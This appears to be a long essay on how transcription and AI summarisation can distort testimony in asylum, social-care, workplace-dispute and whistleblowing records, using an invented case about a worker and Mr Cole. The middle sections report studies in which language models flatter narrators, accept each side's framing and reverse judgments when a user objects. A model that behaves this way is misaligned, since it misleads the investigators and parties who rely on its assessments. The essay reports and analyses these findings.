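*Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* reports an experiment in which eyewitnesses gave one account immediately and another some days later. About a fifth of what they recalled the second time was new, and roughly 70% of the new details were correct, compared with 88% of the details they gave both times. Outright contradictions were extremely rare, so a contradiction needs an explanation, at least when it comes from someone without trauma. How consistent a witness was overall barely predicted how accurate they were overall (the correlation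 was 0.16, which could be due to chance), so consistency is better evidence about a particular detail than about the witness.

It is also hard to decide which details are peripheral. In the refugee study, the participants decided this for themselves. The exact date may be peripheral to the worker, who mostly remembers being frightened, but central to an investigator who wants to check the leave records. A case may depend on the details a truthful person is most likely to get wrong, and software can't identify those details without asking the speaker.

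### Stories that pass through other people's words

Asylum applicants often speak through an interpreter, so the words in the English record are the interpreter's. If one interpreter translates a verb as "hit" and another translates the same verb as "beat", the English transcripts will suggest that the applicant's account escalated when it didn't. Only the original-language audio can show this, so an organisation that records just the English cannot check whether the applicant changed the verb. Translation may also remove a hedge or a phrase showing how the speaker knows something, before any software is involved.

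The linguist Jan Blommaert studied African asylum seekers in Belgium in *Investigating Narrative Inequality* (2001). They often told long stories full of local detail, in varieties of European languages that their listeners didn't share. Officials then retold each story in notes, reports and decisions. Blommaert argued that the system still treated the final text as the applicant's own story and held the applicant responsible for its gaps. He called this narrative inequality because people differ in their ability to tell the kind of story the procedure rewards. AI summaries, such as those the Home Office has tried, add another retelling.

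An accurate translation can still mislead. *Assessing asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented migrants*, a guide for clinicians, warns that hearing voices may mean something different to a patient than it does in Western medicine, and advises asking the patient what it means to them. A form with the entry "auditory hallucinations" has no place to record the answer. The guide also recommends checking back often, taking breaks and accepting that one session may not be enough, which all require someone to be in the room with the patient.

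### Dialect and accent

Human transcribers have trouble with unfamiliar dialects too. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested working court reporters in Philadelphia on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. According to Vice, 27 reporters each transcribed 83 everyday sentences, recorded by nine native speakers. Their transcriptions were 82.9% accurate, although court reporters are certified at 95% or 98%. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) adds that errors changed the content of 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions. Some of these errors altered who did what, according to a press release on Science Codex. Isolated sentences are probably harder to follow than connected testimony, but court reporters' transcripts become the official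 record.

Speech recognition has a similar weakness. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite a 2020 test of five commercial systems that made roughly twice as many errors for speakers of African American English, even when the words were identical. They ran five systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers to see which features of the dialect caused errors. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly affected only that word. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but they didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

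Small errors of this kind could matter a great deal in testimony. Speakers may shorten past-tense endings, so "I refused" might become "I refuse". Mojarad and Tang also cite an example in which software could transcribe "be comin'" as "became". In African American English, "be" in this position marks a habitual action. A witness who says "he be comin' to my desk" is describing a pattern, as the worker did with "whenever", and a transcript that says "became" would lose that meaning.

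The evidence so far suggests that newer systems don't reliably narrow the gap in error rates between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern English accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for English with a Vietnamese accent. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets.

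These are worst cases by design, so the typical gap is smaller. But most of the recordings were of people reading aloud, which should be easier to transcribe than an interview. Some recent systems had gaps of about 10 points for scripted sentences and 20 for unscripted speech. A newer system can also be much worse than an older one. On one set of recordings, a system that Meta released in 2023 had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier OpenAI system for speakers whose first language was Nkore, a Ugandan language. An organisation that changes supplier should therefore test the new system on its own speakers, even if the advertised accuracy is higher.

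Harrington and colleagues studied British recordings without a standard-accent comparison group, so their results can't show how much accuracy differs between accents, but they do show what the errors look like. The system got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, once out of three. It turned "Gurmukhi", a script used for Punjabi, into "good monkey". In 69 places, even trained phoneticians couldn't make out what the speaker had said. The system supplied words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking the omission. A careful human would have written "inaudible", which gives the investigator a reason to ask.

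### Speech impairments

Dysarthria is a disorder of speech muscle control caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 phrases from eight speakers, recorded with a microphone close to the speaker's mouth.

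| Severity | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 51.8% | 68.8% |

These figures are rough because there were only eight speakers, and individuals differed widely. Among the four with severe dysarthria, the average across services ranged from 49% to 78%. The tests took place in September 2025, so newer services may do better. But the difference between mild and severe dysarthria is so large that a single accuracy figure for "disabled speakers" would be meaningless. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), which used 11,218 recordings with severity ratings, also found that errors rose with severity, most steeply in the middle of the scale.

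GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language when transcribing severely impaired speech. Telling it to transcribe the English verbatim cut its error rate for these speakers from 60.1% to 52.9%. This is a useful improvement, but the transcripts are still too inaccurate to rely on as evidence.

When a person stammers, it isn't obvious what a correct transcript would be. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) gives the example of a recording that a system might transcribe as "and I got it" or as "and i got i i got it". A journalist would prefer the first version, and a speech therapist the second. An investigator has reasons to want both. The clean version is easier to read and doesn't make a stammer look like hesitation about the facts, but software that removes repetitions may also remove a real hesitation or a correction. It seems best to keep the recording and the literal transcript and, if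 the person agrees, to note that they stammer.

### AI transcription in social work

Social workers have more experience of using these tools with vulnerable people than almost anyone. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published *Scribe and Prejudice* about their experience. The researchers spoke to 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with people's legal rights in social care.

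The researchers heard about some serious errors. One tool indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts when the client had said nothing of the kind, and the social worker caught the error only by checking. Other tools got names wrong or had trouble with accents and dialects. BASW, the social workers' professional association, quotes the report's warning that people later use these records to understand significant events in their lives and to seek redress.

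Some records also clearly flattened children's experiences. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from a Scottish centre for children's care, the institute's Oliver Bruff described records that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when what mattered was a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One social worker called the way a tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. CASCAIDr describes the tools' typical style as more formal and clinical than current good practice. A young adult who asks to see their file might find it accurate but not recognise their childhood in it.

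Recording can change what people say. Social workers told the researchers that some children were uncomfortable with a recording device because of bad experiences in police interviews. Other social workers would not use the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia, because a listening device would distress them. Some police forces have banned AI transcription in meetings with social workers and children.

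Nearly every council relies on the social worker to check the output, but some staff spend up to an hour on this and others about two minutes. According to Bruff, none of those interviewed thought they were missing errors in their own work, though several worried about their colleagues' records. This conflict is a good reason to measure errors instead of asking staff about them, but most councils measure only efficiency. The research is also based on what staff said, so it is much stronger evidence that these problems occur than of how often they do.

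### When the tools help people to be heard

The same interviews also give good reasons to use the tools. Many social workers said they could pay more attention to people when they weren't taking notes. One used the time she saved to message children about ordinary things, such as how school had gone. CASCAIDr adds that some disabled and neurodivergent staff found the tools transformative. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) argues that social workers could gain considerably more time with the people in their care, provided that someone reviews the output properly.

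Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week and that records had become more detailed. He thinks the extra detail will matter to adults who come back to read their files. His council decided not to use the time saved to give social workers more cases, but other councils may. These are a manager's impressions of a tool he chose, but they are consistent with what the institute heard elsewhere.

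Software can also pick up things that a busy person misses. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, four South Korean social workers who visit older people at home used an AI tool for two weeks and reported that it brought up information they had missed during interviews. And with an error rate of about 1%, someone with mild dysarthria may be able to dictate their own statement, without a relative or carer who might put it differently.

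Meers, Leishman and Salter asked 1,127 carers in England to judge an imaginary assessment of someone's care needs. Each carer read a version with handwritten notes, with AI notes that a social worker checked, or with AI notes and no mention of a check. The third version scored much lower on nearly every measure. Checked AI notes scored higher than handwritten ones on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on whether the person was "treated as a person, not just a case". Even from a short description, carers seem to have noticed the risk that AI notes could reduce a person to a case. People going through a real assessment might react differently.

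### The argument from epistemic injustice

Some philosophers argue that treating someone unfairly as a source of knowledge is a distinct kind of injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't understand an experience or explain it to others because their society has no adequate concept for it and people like them had little part in shaping its concepts. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

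Kristie Dotson's 2011 article *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* describes "testimonial smothering", in which speakers leave something out because they see that the audience won't understand it and that saying it would be risky. The audience may never learn that anything was left out.

One could build an argument against AI-made records from these ideas:

1. People who decide cases rely partly on how clear and coherent a record looks.
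2. AI-made records are less accurate, or look less coherent, for some groups that are already at a disadvantage.
3. Readers therefore believe people in these groups less than they should.
4. Standard categories have no place for some of what these people mean, so readers also misunderstand them.
5. People who expect this will say less.
6. AI-made records therefore deny these people a fair chance to contribute what they know to decisions about their own lives.

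The Swedish officials' rule of thumb supports the first premise. The second is well established for speech recognition, but there is much less evidence about summaries and lists of claims.

*Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) is the closest test of the third premise. The researchers showed 207 American adults short talks with either accurate subtitles or ones full of real errors from Google Meet. Bad subtitles lowered the speakers' average combined score for how clearly they talked and how knowledgeable they seemed from about 3.9 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. Viewers marked the speakers down for the software's mistakes even though they could hear the talks. Someone who reads a transcript without the audio may be even less able to tell whose mistakes they are.

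But the researchers had also used AI to give the same speakers an American or an Indian accent, and the accent made no difference to the ratings when the subtitles were equally good. If that is typical, a bad transcript harms people even if the reader isn't prejudiced, so the harm doesn't quite fit Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice. A defender of the argument could say that the injustice happens earlier, in decisions about whose speech to test. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports for the systems they studied, and only 12 dealt with a range of accents at all.

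The clinicians' warning about hearing voices is a good example of the fourth premise. Even so, a form can lack a category for something that society already understands. The worker's investigator would understand why someone with a visa keeps quiet, and only needs a record that includes the reason.

The fifth premise is plausible but has the weakest support. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans changed how they spoke so that voice technology would recognise them, which is a mild form of what Dotson describes. The children who disliked the recording device are another possible case. But people also stay silent out of shame or to keep control of their own story, and these reasons would apply with a human note-taker too. To find out what effect AI has, researchers would have to compare what people disclose with and without it.

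### Standard forms as protection

The best reply to this argument is that people working without forms can be much less fair. In a conference abstract in *Oral and Posters, June 8*, Jane Herlihy warns that assessing an asylum seeker's credibility "risks being highly subjective". An official who dislikes an applicant's manner can dismiss the account as a poor story without giving reasons that an appeal judge could examine. A form requires the official to ask everyone the same questions and give a reason under each heading. The Philadelphia court reporters show that a human listener does not guarantee a fair record. The fixed vocabulary of the Salvadoran human rights database helped connect thousands of testimonies to the officers responsible, which would have been harder with unstructured stories.

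This is a convincing reason to keep forms, but it doesn't justify every form. A rule can treat everyone identically and still disadvantage the same people each time. Counting discrepancies, for example, is consistent and easy to review, but would probably disadvantage traumatised people.

Much of the conflict disappears if the organisation standardises the questions and leaves the answers in the speaker's words. A required field for "reason for any delay, as the person gave it" protects the worker when an investigator wouldn't have thought to ask. The entry for June would read "Delay: 14 weeks. The worker said, 'My visa depends on this job, so I kept my head down.'"

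## Treating both sides fairly in disputes, misconduct reports and whistleblowing

A record can be fair to the worker and still be unfair to Mr Cole, whose side nobody has written down yet. Fairness to the accuser requires stating the allegation exactly as seriously as they made it. The accused must also be given claims that are specific enough to answer and not worded as findings.

"There are concerns about Mr Cole's record-keeping" fails both duties because it leaves out the instruction to change dates and gives him no act or date to respond to. "Mr Cole falsified two forms on 3 March" is specific enough, but it states as fact something the worker never quite alleged.

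The duties to the complainant and to the accused, Mr Cole, usually support each other. For example, a date makes the allegation stronger and lets Mr Cole check where he was. The duties conflict mainly when the details would reveal who complained.

### Adding Mr Cole's reply

Suppose Mr Cole gives the investigator this reply:

> I asked the worker to correct the date on one form, because it was wrong. Nobody refused. I cut the worker's shifts on 10 March, but everyone lost hours that month. I wasn't worried about the audit.

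A short summary would probably reduce his response to "denies the allegations", although he has accepted two important parts of them. A table of claims shows where the two sides agree.

| Claim | The worker | Mr Cole | Status | Evidence that would decide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mr Cole wanted the worker to change dates on inspection forms | Yes, on two forms | Yes, on one form | Agreed for one form, disputed for the other | Both forms and any earlier versions |
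| The original date was wrong | Not asked | Yes | Unanswered by the worker | The inspector's diary |
| The worker refused | Yes | No | Disputed | Who changed the form and when, any messages |
| Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts | Yes | Yes, on 10 March | Agreed | The rota, to confirm the date |
| Everyone lost hours that month | Not asked | Yes | Unanswered by the worker | The whole team's rotas |
| The refusal was the reason for the cut | Suggested, not stated | Gives another reason | Disputed, if the worker alleges it | Earlier drafts of the rota, the size of each person's cut |
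| Mr Cole was scared of the audit | Thinks so | No | Disputed | Perhaps nothing conclusive, but his messages may help |
| He did "the same" to Sam | Heard it from Sam | No answer | Unanswered by Mr Cole | Sam's account and her rota |
| The worker felt threatened whenever he closed the door | Yes | No answer | Unanswered by Mr Cole | Dates from the worker, what colleagues noticed |

After the reply, the investigator no longer needs to prove that Mr Cole cut the shifts, but does need to check the rest of the team's hours. If everyone else lost a tenth of their hours and the worker lost half, Mr Cole's explanation accounts for only part of the worker's cut.

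Two rows still need a response from the worker, who hasn't heard Mr Cole's explanation. An investigator who stops after collecting an accusation and a reply has given only one side a chance to respond to the other. Marking a claim "unanswered" doesn't mean Mr Cole admitted it. He may have forgotten to mention Sam, or the investigator may never have asked about her, so the investigator should record which happened.

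Software can draft this table, but it has to match claims across the two accounts, which is harder than extracting them from one. It might list "two forms" and "one form" as separate incidents, or merge them and lose the disagreement.

### Rows that take sides

Each of these rows sounds factual, and each takes a side.

| Wording | Whom it favours | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mr Cole told the worker to falsify two forms." | The worker | The new dates were false, and there were two forms |
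| "Mr Cole asked the worker to correct an error." | Mr Cole | The original date was wrong |
| "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts after the refusal." | The worker | The worker refused |
| "The worker's shifts fell in line with the team's." | Mr Cole | The cuts were similar in size |
| "The worker has no proof that there was a second form." | Mr Cole | The worker has to prove it, although the employer holds the forms |

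The problem with the row about the refusal may be the easiest to miss. The row also says that Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts. He agrees that he did, so he might approve the row and seem to admit that the worker refused. It's better to write "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts on 10 March" and put the refusal in its own row.

The number of rows can also mislead, because it depends partly on how finely the software splits each account. A useful test of the wording is to show each row to both people and ask whether it describes their disagreement correctly. They can often agree on that even when they disagree about the facts.

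Overly careful wording can weaken the allegation. If the worker, when asked, says that no inspection took place on the new dates, then "The new dates were false" belongs in the table as the worker's claim, however serious it sounds. Mr Cole needs to know about this accusation to answer it.

### Leaning towards whoever tells the story

Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user too much. If a model favours whoever is speaking, it may write a harsher list of allegations from the worker's account and a milder one from Mr Cole's.

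*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge the two sides of a dispute consistently. It used 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In each case, the voters had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models read the two versions separately and answered only whether the narrator was in the wrong. A consistent judge would clear one narrator and blame the other, but on average the models cleared both in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for a small Llama model.

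A model that answered by tossing a coin would clear both narrators 25% of the time, so several models did much worse than chance. But a model that blamed every narrator would score a perfect zero, so a low score doesn't prove a model is fair.

The framing result is probably more relevant to claim extraction. When the models could reply freely, they accepted the narrator's framing in both versions of 76% of the conflicts. A model that did this with a workplace dispute might accept in one version that the worker refused to falsify records, and in the other that Mr Cole merely corrected an error.

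The test is less reliable when the rewritten stories lose important details. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of them had. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

Newer models still do this, and how often depends on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 of the paired conflicts through both the consumer apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use to build products.

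| Model | Cleared both narrators, API | Cleared both narrators, consumer app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Klem and Peters suspect that the apps include extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but they couldn't establish the cause in their study. A supplier's test of its own product gives an employer little evidence of what happens when an investigator pastes a complaint into the ordinary app.

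Rewriting the complaint in the third person doesn't reliably fix this. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, it only reduced how often GPT-4o cleared both narrators from 40% to 35%, and it made almost no difference to a large Llama model. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models on 2,939 conflicts from the same forum. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different viewpoint changed 24.3%, and the third-person versions tended to move the blame from one person to both or neither. Investigators usually write their notes in the third person, so that alone might soften an allegation.

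The form of the question mattered even more. The models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict and then explain it, but in only 9.2% when they received the story with no instructions. Part of the drop came from replies that gave no verdict. Still, an investigator who pastes in a complaint without instructions is likely to get a reply sympathetic to the person who complained.

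Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to a story made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, so the lean isn't simple obedience. Models may also lean in the opposite direction. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) suggests that they may support a speaker who describes being hurt, but explain away the behaviour of a more senior person when an outsider tells the story. The dataset was too small to establish this. If it is right, a model would favour the worker when given the worker's own words, but Mr Cole when given a manager's summary of them.

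Chatbots may also affect an account before any investigator hears it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed personal disputes with an AI. Talking to a sycophantic model left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Either the worker or Mr Cole could have discussed the dispute with such a model before the interview.

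These tests all measure a model's judgment of who was right or its response to a user, and nobody seems to have tested whether lists of extracted claims show the same bias. Until then, it is sensible to run both accounts through the same prompt, ask for claims instead of opinions, and have the model state the best case for each reading. Cheng and colleagues found some support for that last step. When voters had blamed the person who wrote a post, GPT-4o accepted that person's framing 34 percentage points more often than humans did. Asking it for two opposite perspectives reduced the gap to 16 points.

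### When one side argues better

An investigator who gives a model both accounts avoids relying on a single narrator, but one person may write much better than the other. Mr Cole may have help from a lawyer, while the worker may be writing in a second language.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how easily arguments sway models that are judging legal disputes. They used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed, so either answer was defensible. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Models in 20 different set-ups then acted as the judge, each reading the facts and one argument per side. Some of these models had also written arguments.

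Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so each should win about half the time if the quality of argument makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25, which is how far the win rate is from 50%. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of trials across all pairs, and between 63% and over 90% when the gap in skill was largest.

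Some of this is appropriate, since a hearing is only useful if the judge can be persuaded. The effect of order is harder to excuse. When the researchers repeated trials with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed, the winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting, compared with about 50% for a judge that decided at random.

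GPT-5 nano also shows why a low persuadability score can be misleading. It had one of the lowest scores of any judge on that setting, but it abandoned its original decision in 82% of trials when it heard an argument from only one side. It seems to have scored low because it couldn't tell the two arguments apart, rather than because it was independent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a larger reasoning budget, changed its decision in 11% of trials when it received the case again with an argument for the other side, and in 55% when the same argument arrived as a user's reply to its earlier decision. So if Mr Cole objects to a draft, the investigator should start a new conversation containing both sides' material, because typing his objection under the draft may be enough to reverse it.

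The outcomes of these cases depended on the law, and the facts were already agreed. A model's leanings may be larger or smaller in a dispute about facts, such as what someone said on 3 March.

Human judges can be biased too. *Judge AI* (2026) compares models with human judges who had decided the same war crimes case. The judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant, even though sympathy was legally irrelevant. The models, like law students, applied the law more mechanically. Simulated jurors seem less detached. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that their early impressions tended to stick and that a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt the defendant. An AI judge may therefore avoid one human bias but introduce others, such as sensitivity to the order of the documents.

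### The AI arbitrator for construction disputes

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in 2025. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* and a description by the law firm Dechert give roughly this sequence:

1. Each party submits a position statement, evidence and legal authorities.
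2. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm that it got them right or edit them.
3. It summarises the whole case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment.
4. A human arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then has the software produce a legal analysis and a draft award, which is the decision.
5. The arbitrator revises the draft and issues the award.

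Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* puts the draft award before the human review. This order matters because an arbitrator who reads a finished decision before thinking about the issues may only look for mistakes in it, rather than test it against their own view.

Letting each party correct its own claims before anyone judges them is a good way to meet the duty to the accuser. The parties don't see the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association, so they can't object if the software summarizes a claim correctly but misapplies it in the reasoning. Parties don't normally see a human arbitrator's draft either, but that arbitrator hasn't delegated the first version to software.

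The AAA calls the parties the ["first level of human oversight"]. That works best when both have lawyers, as construction companies often do. A worker without a lawyer in a dispute with an employer would have to spot alone what the summary left out.

The system also avoids most of the difficulties of testimony. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, both sides must agree to use it, and at the time it took only low-value cases decided on documents, without live witnesses or complicated facts. The worker's complaint would not qualify because it depends on a conversation. The AAA planned to expand into other industries and higher-value claims.

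The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the system learned from more than 1,500 past construction awards. Awards record arbitrators' decisions, but they are a poor guide to whether a summary was fair to the losing side, because the losing side didn't write them. Nobody appears to have published how often parties correct the summaries, how often arbitrators change the drafts, or whether the outcomes differ from those of ordinary arbitration.

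### Allegations hidden by complaint categories

Organisations often lose part of an allegation before any dispute begins, when someone decides what kind of complaint it is. *Beneath the Surface*, by the Chicago journalism organisation Invisible Institute, reports that each complaint against the city's police gets one primary category, chosen by the person who takes it in, even if it contains several allegations. A complaint filed as "illegal search" may also describe sexual violence, which a count by category would miss.

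Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches* describes how the institute used machine learning to search the text of 27,000 complaints from 2011 to 2015, which a lawsuit had made public. More than 200 volunteers met weekly over five months to read complaints, and labelled over 4,000 of them. The team used these labels to train a program called Judy to find similar allegations in the rest.

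The institute partnered with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Patrick Ball, who built the Salvadoran database, designed the way HRDAG processes data. HRDAG's *How Machine Learning Makes Visible Gender-Based Violence by Police* (2021) lists some of the new categories, including "sexual violation", "home invasion", "neglect" and "policing parents and children". Some categories describe what the officer allegedly did and others describe who was affected, so one complaint can appear under several.

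One search led to an investigation into how the police dealt with missing-persons cases. In Pulitzer on the Road's *Transcript for Trina Reynolds-Tyler and Sarah Conway*, Reynolds-Tyler, who led the project, says it identified 54 complaints about these cases. HRDAG's *Tech Note* (2025) says the allegations ranged from officers refusing to take reports to an officer closing a case before finding the young person. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Missing in Chicago*, the two reporters then substantiated nearly all the types of allegation. They also found that detectives had closed several cases while the person was still missing, including those of two teenage girls who were later found murdered.

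This is probably the best example of AI helping accusers to be heard. The process also protected the accused, because the software found complaints worth reading and reporters then looked for evidence. Still, substantiating a type of allegation doesn't prove each of the 54 complaints, and an officer named in one of them is entitled to have that made clear.

None of these accounts includes error rates for Judy, so it isn't clear how many relevant complaints it missed. The volunteers also chose the categories it could look for. That was the purpose of the project, but an employer that copied the method would need to let people with different concerns choose the categories.

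What happened to the complaints in Chicago could easily happen to the worker's. If the personnel system allows only one category and a clerk picks "rota dispute", the inspection forms won't show up in any later search. Allowing several categories per complaint would fix this cheaply, without AI.

### When an exact claim identifies its source

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing they learned about through their work. In this invented example, the worker would be a whistleblower if they reported the forms through a confidential channel. A precise record could then expose them, because each added detail reduces the number of people who could have made the report.

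| Claim | Possible sources |
| --- | --- |
| A supervisor told an employee to change dates on inspection forms. | 60 |
| Mr Cole told an employee to change dates on inspection forms. | 12 |
| Mr Cole did so on 3 March. | 5 |
| The instruction concerned two particular forms. | 2 |
| The employee refused, and Mr Cole then cut their shifts. | 1 |

The last row doesn't name the worker, but Mr Cole will know at once from the details who it is. Decontextualisation adds such details to make a claim easier to check. Removing names afterwards doesn't help, and keeping the worker's exact words may make things worse if Mr Cole recognises a favourite phrase. The sentence about Sam could also identify the worker, because Sam may have told only one person.

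The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets confidentiality duties that cover this problem. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product and transport safety, and many member states have extended it further. Its main rules on identity are these:

- Only the authorised staff who receive or follow up reports may learn who the whistleblower is, unless the whistleblower explicitly agrees.
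- The same protection applies to any information from which someone could work out the whistleblower's identity, directly or indirectly.
- Reporting channels must also protect third parties named in a report, such as Sam.
- An organisation may disclose the identity without consent only where the law requires it for an official investigation or court case, and the disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The whistleblower should normally hear about it first.
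- The accused keeps the presumption of innocence and the rights to be heard and to see their file. Their identity also stays confidential during the investigation.

The rule about indirect identification is the one extraction software is most likely to break. A tool that deletes names but then emails the last row of the table to Mr Cole's department has probably disclosed the worker's identity. Pasting the report into a public chatbot is also risky, because the company that runs it isn't among the authorised staff. An employer can hire an outside company to run its channel, but that company must offer the same safeguards.

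The two duties conflict here. Mr Cole can't properly answer "someone has concerns about inspection dates", but a version specific enough for him to answer would identify the worker. The investigator can often postpone the choice by starting with the documents. If an audit of every supervisor's forms for the quarter finds two altered dates, the investigator can ask Mr Cole to explain them without mentioning any conversation. He gets a specific question, and nobody has to rely on the worker's word.

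This doesn't work for the cut in shifts, because the investigator can't ask why one worker lost hours without naming that worker. The investigator should keep that claim in a restricted record, tell the worker what pursuing it would reveal, and ask for consent. Some workers will then drop the claim, which weakens the record, but the decision is theirs. Software that puts every extracted claim into one shared list takes that decision away from them.

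### Sorting reports by urgency

An organisation with thousands of reports may want software to decide which ones people read first. Published accounts of AI doing this with whistleblowers' reports are hard to find, so it is hard to judge how well it works. The Chicago project is the closest documented case, but it sorted old complaints that were already public, and no one's safety depended on how quickly someone read them.

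The task is hard because the 54 complaints about missing persons were only one in 500 of the collection. If a sorter found all 54 but wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, it would flag about 270 irrelevant complaints, and only about one in six of its flags would be right. That is still a great improvement on reading all 27,000 complaints, provided that people treat a flag as a reason to read a complaint and not as evidence against the officer.

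Missed reports are the more serious problem, because a report at the bottom of the queue may never reach anyone who could notice the mistake. The short, vague reports that frightened people write are probably the most likely to end up there. Ranking reports by checkable detail would also reward whistleblowers for including the details that identify them.

One argument for sorting reports with software is that fewer people need to see each one, which helps with confidentiality if the employer controls the system. A reasonable arrangement would let the software change the order in which reports are read but never close one, and have a person read a random sample of the low-ranked reports every week to count what the software missed.

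## Checking extracted claims against the original

Checking a random sample of records shows how often the software makes mistakes, but it doesn't help people whose records are outside the sample. An organisation can also link every claim to the passage it came from, have another program check the claims against the account, or have a person compare the claims with the whole account.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
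| --- | --- | --- |
| A source span for each claim | Invented details, and rewording that changes the meaning | Omissions |
| An automated entailment test | Claims that don't follow from the account | Omissions, and some plausible inferences |
| Full review by a person | Additions, rewording and omissions | Whatever a tired or trusting reader overlooks |
| Sampling | How common errors are | Nearly all the individual errors |

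If the original is a transcript, these checks won't find transcription errors unless somebody also listens to the recording. They also can't recover anything the person never had a chance to say.

### Source spans and automated tests

Suppose the list of claims includes "Mr Cole emailed the worker on 3 March", but the transcript doesn't mention an email. Software that has to quote a passage for each claim will either find nothing to quote or attach a passage that doesn't mention an email. Anyone who reads that passage will see the problem in seconds. Before a person checks the passage, ordinary code should confirm that the quoted words occur in the transcript, as in the work on Slovak verdicts.

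A genuine quotation can also make a bad claim look well supported. An AI might extract the claim "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts because of the refusal" and cite the worker's words, "I refused, and after that he cut my shifts". A hurried reader may see the quotation and not notice that it doesn't support the word "because".

Checking each claim against its source span can't reveal an omission, because a missing claim has no span. To look for omissions, software could shade every passage that a claim cites, and a person could then read the unshaded text. If no claim came from the sentence about Sam, that sentence would stand out. But this only finds passages that produced no claims at all. If the only claim from the worker's opening sentence is "The worker spoke to Mr Cole on 3 March", the whole sentence will be shaded, and the missing instruction to change dates will be easy to overlook.

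An automated entailment test uses a model to check whether each claim must be true if the account is true. Suppose 30 claims in 1,000 go beyond the account, and the test catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 24 errors and about 49 sound claims. Checking 73 claims by hand is much less work than checking 1,000, but six errors would get through. Those six may well be the most plausible errors, especially if the same model extracted and tested the claims, since it could make the same inference twice.

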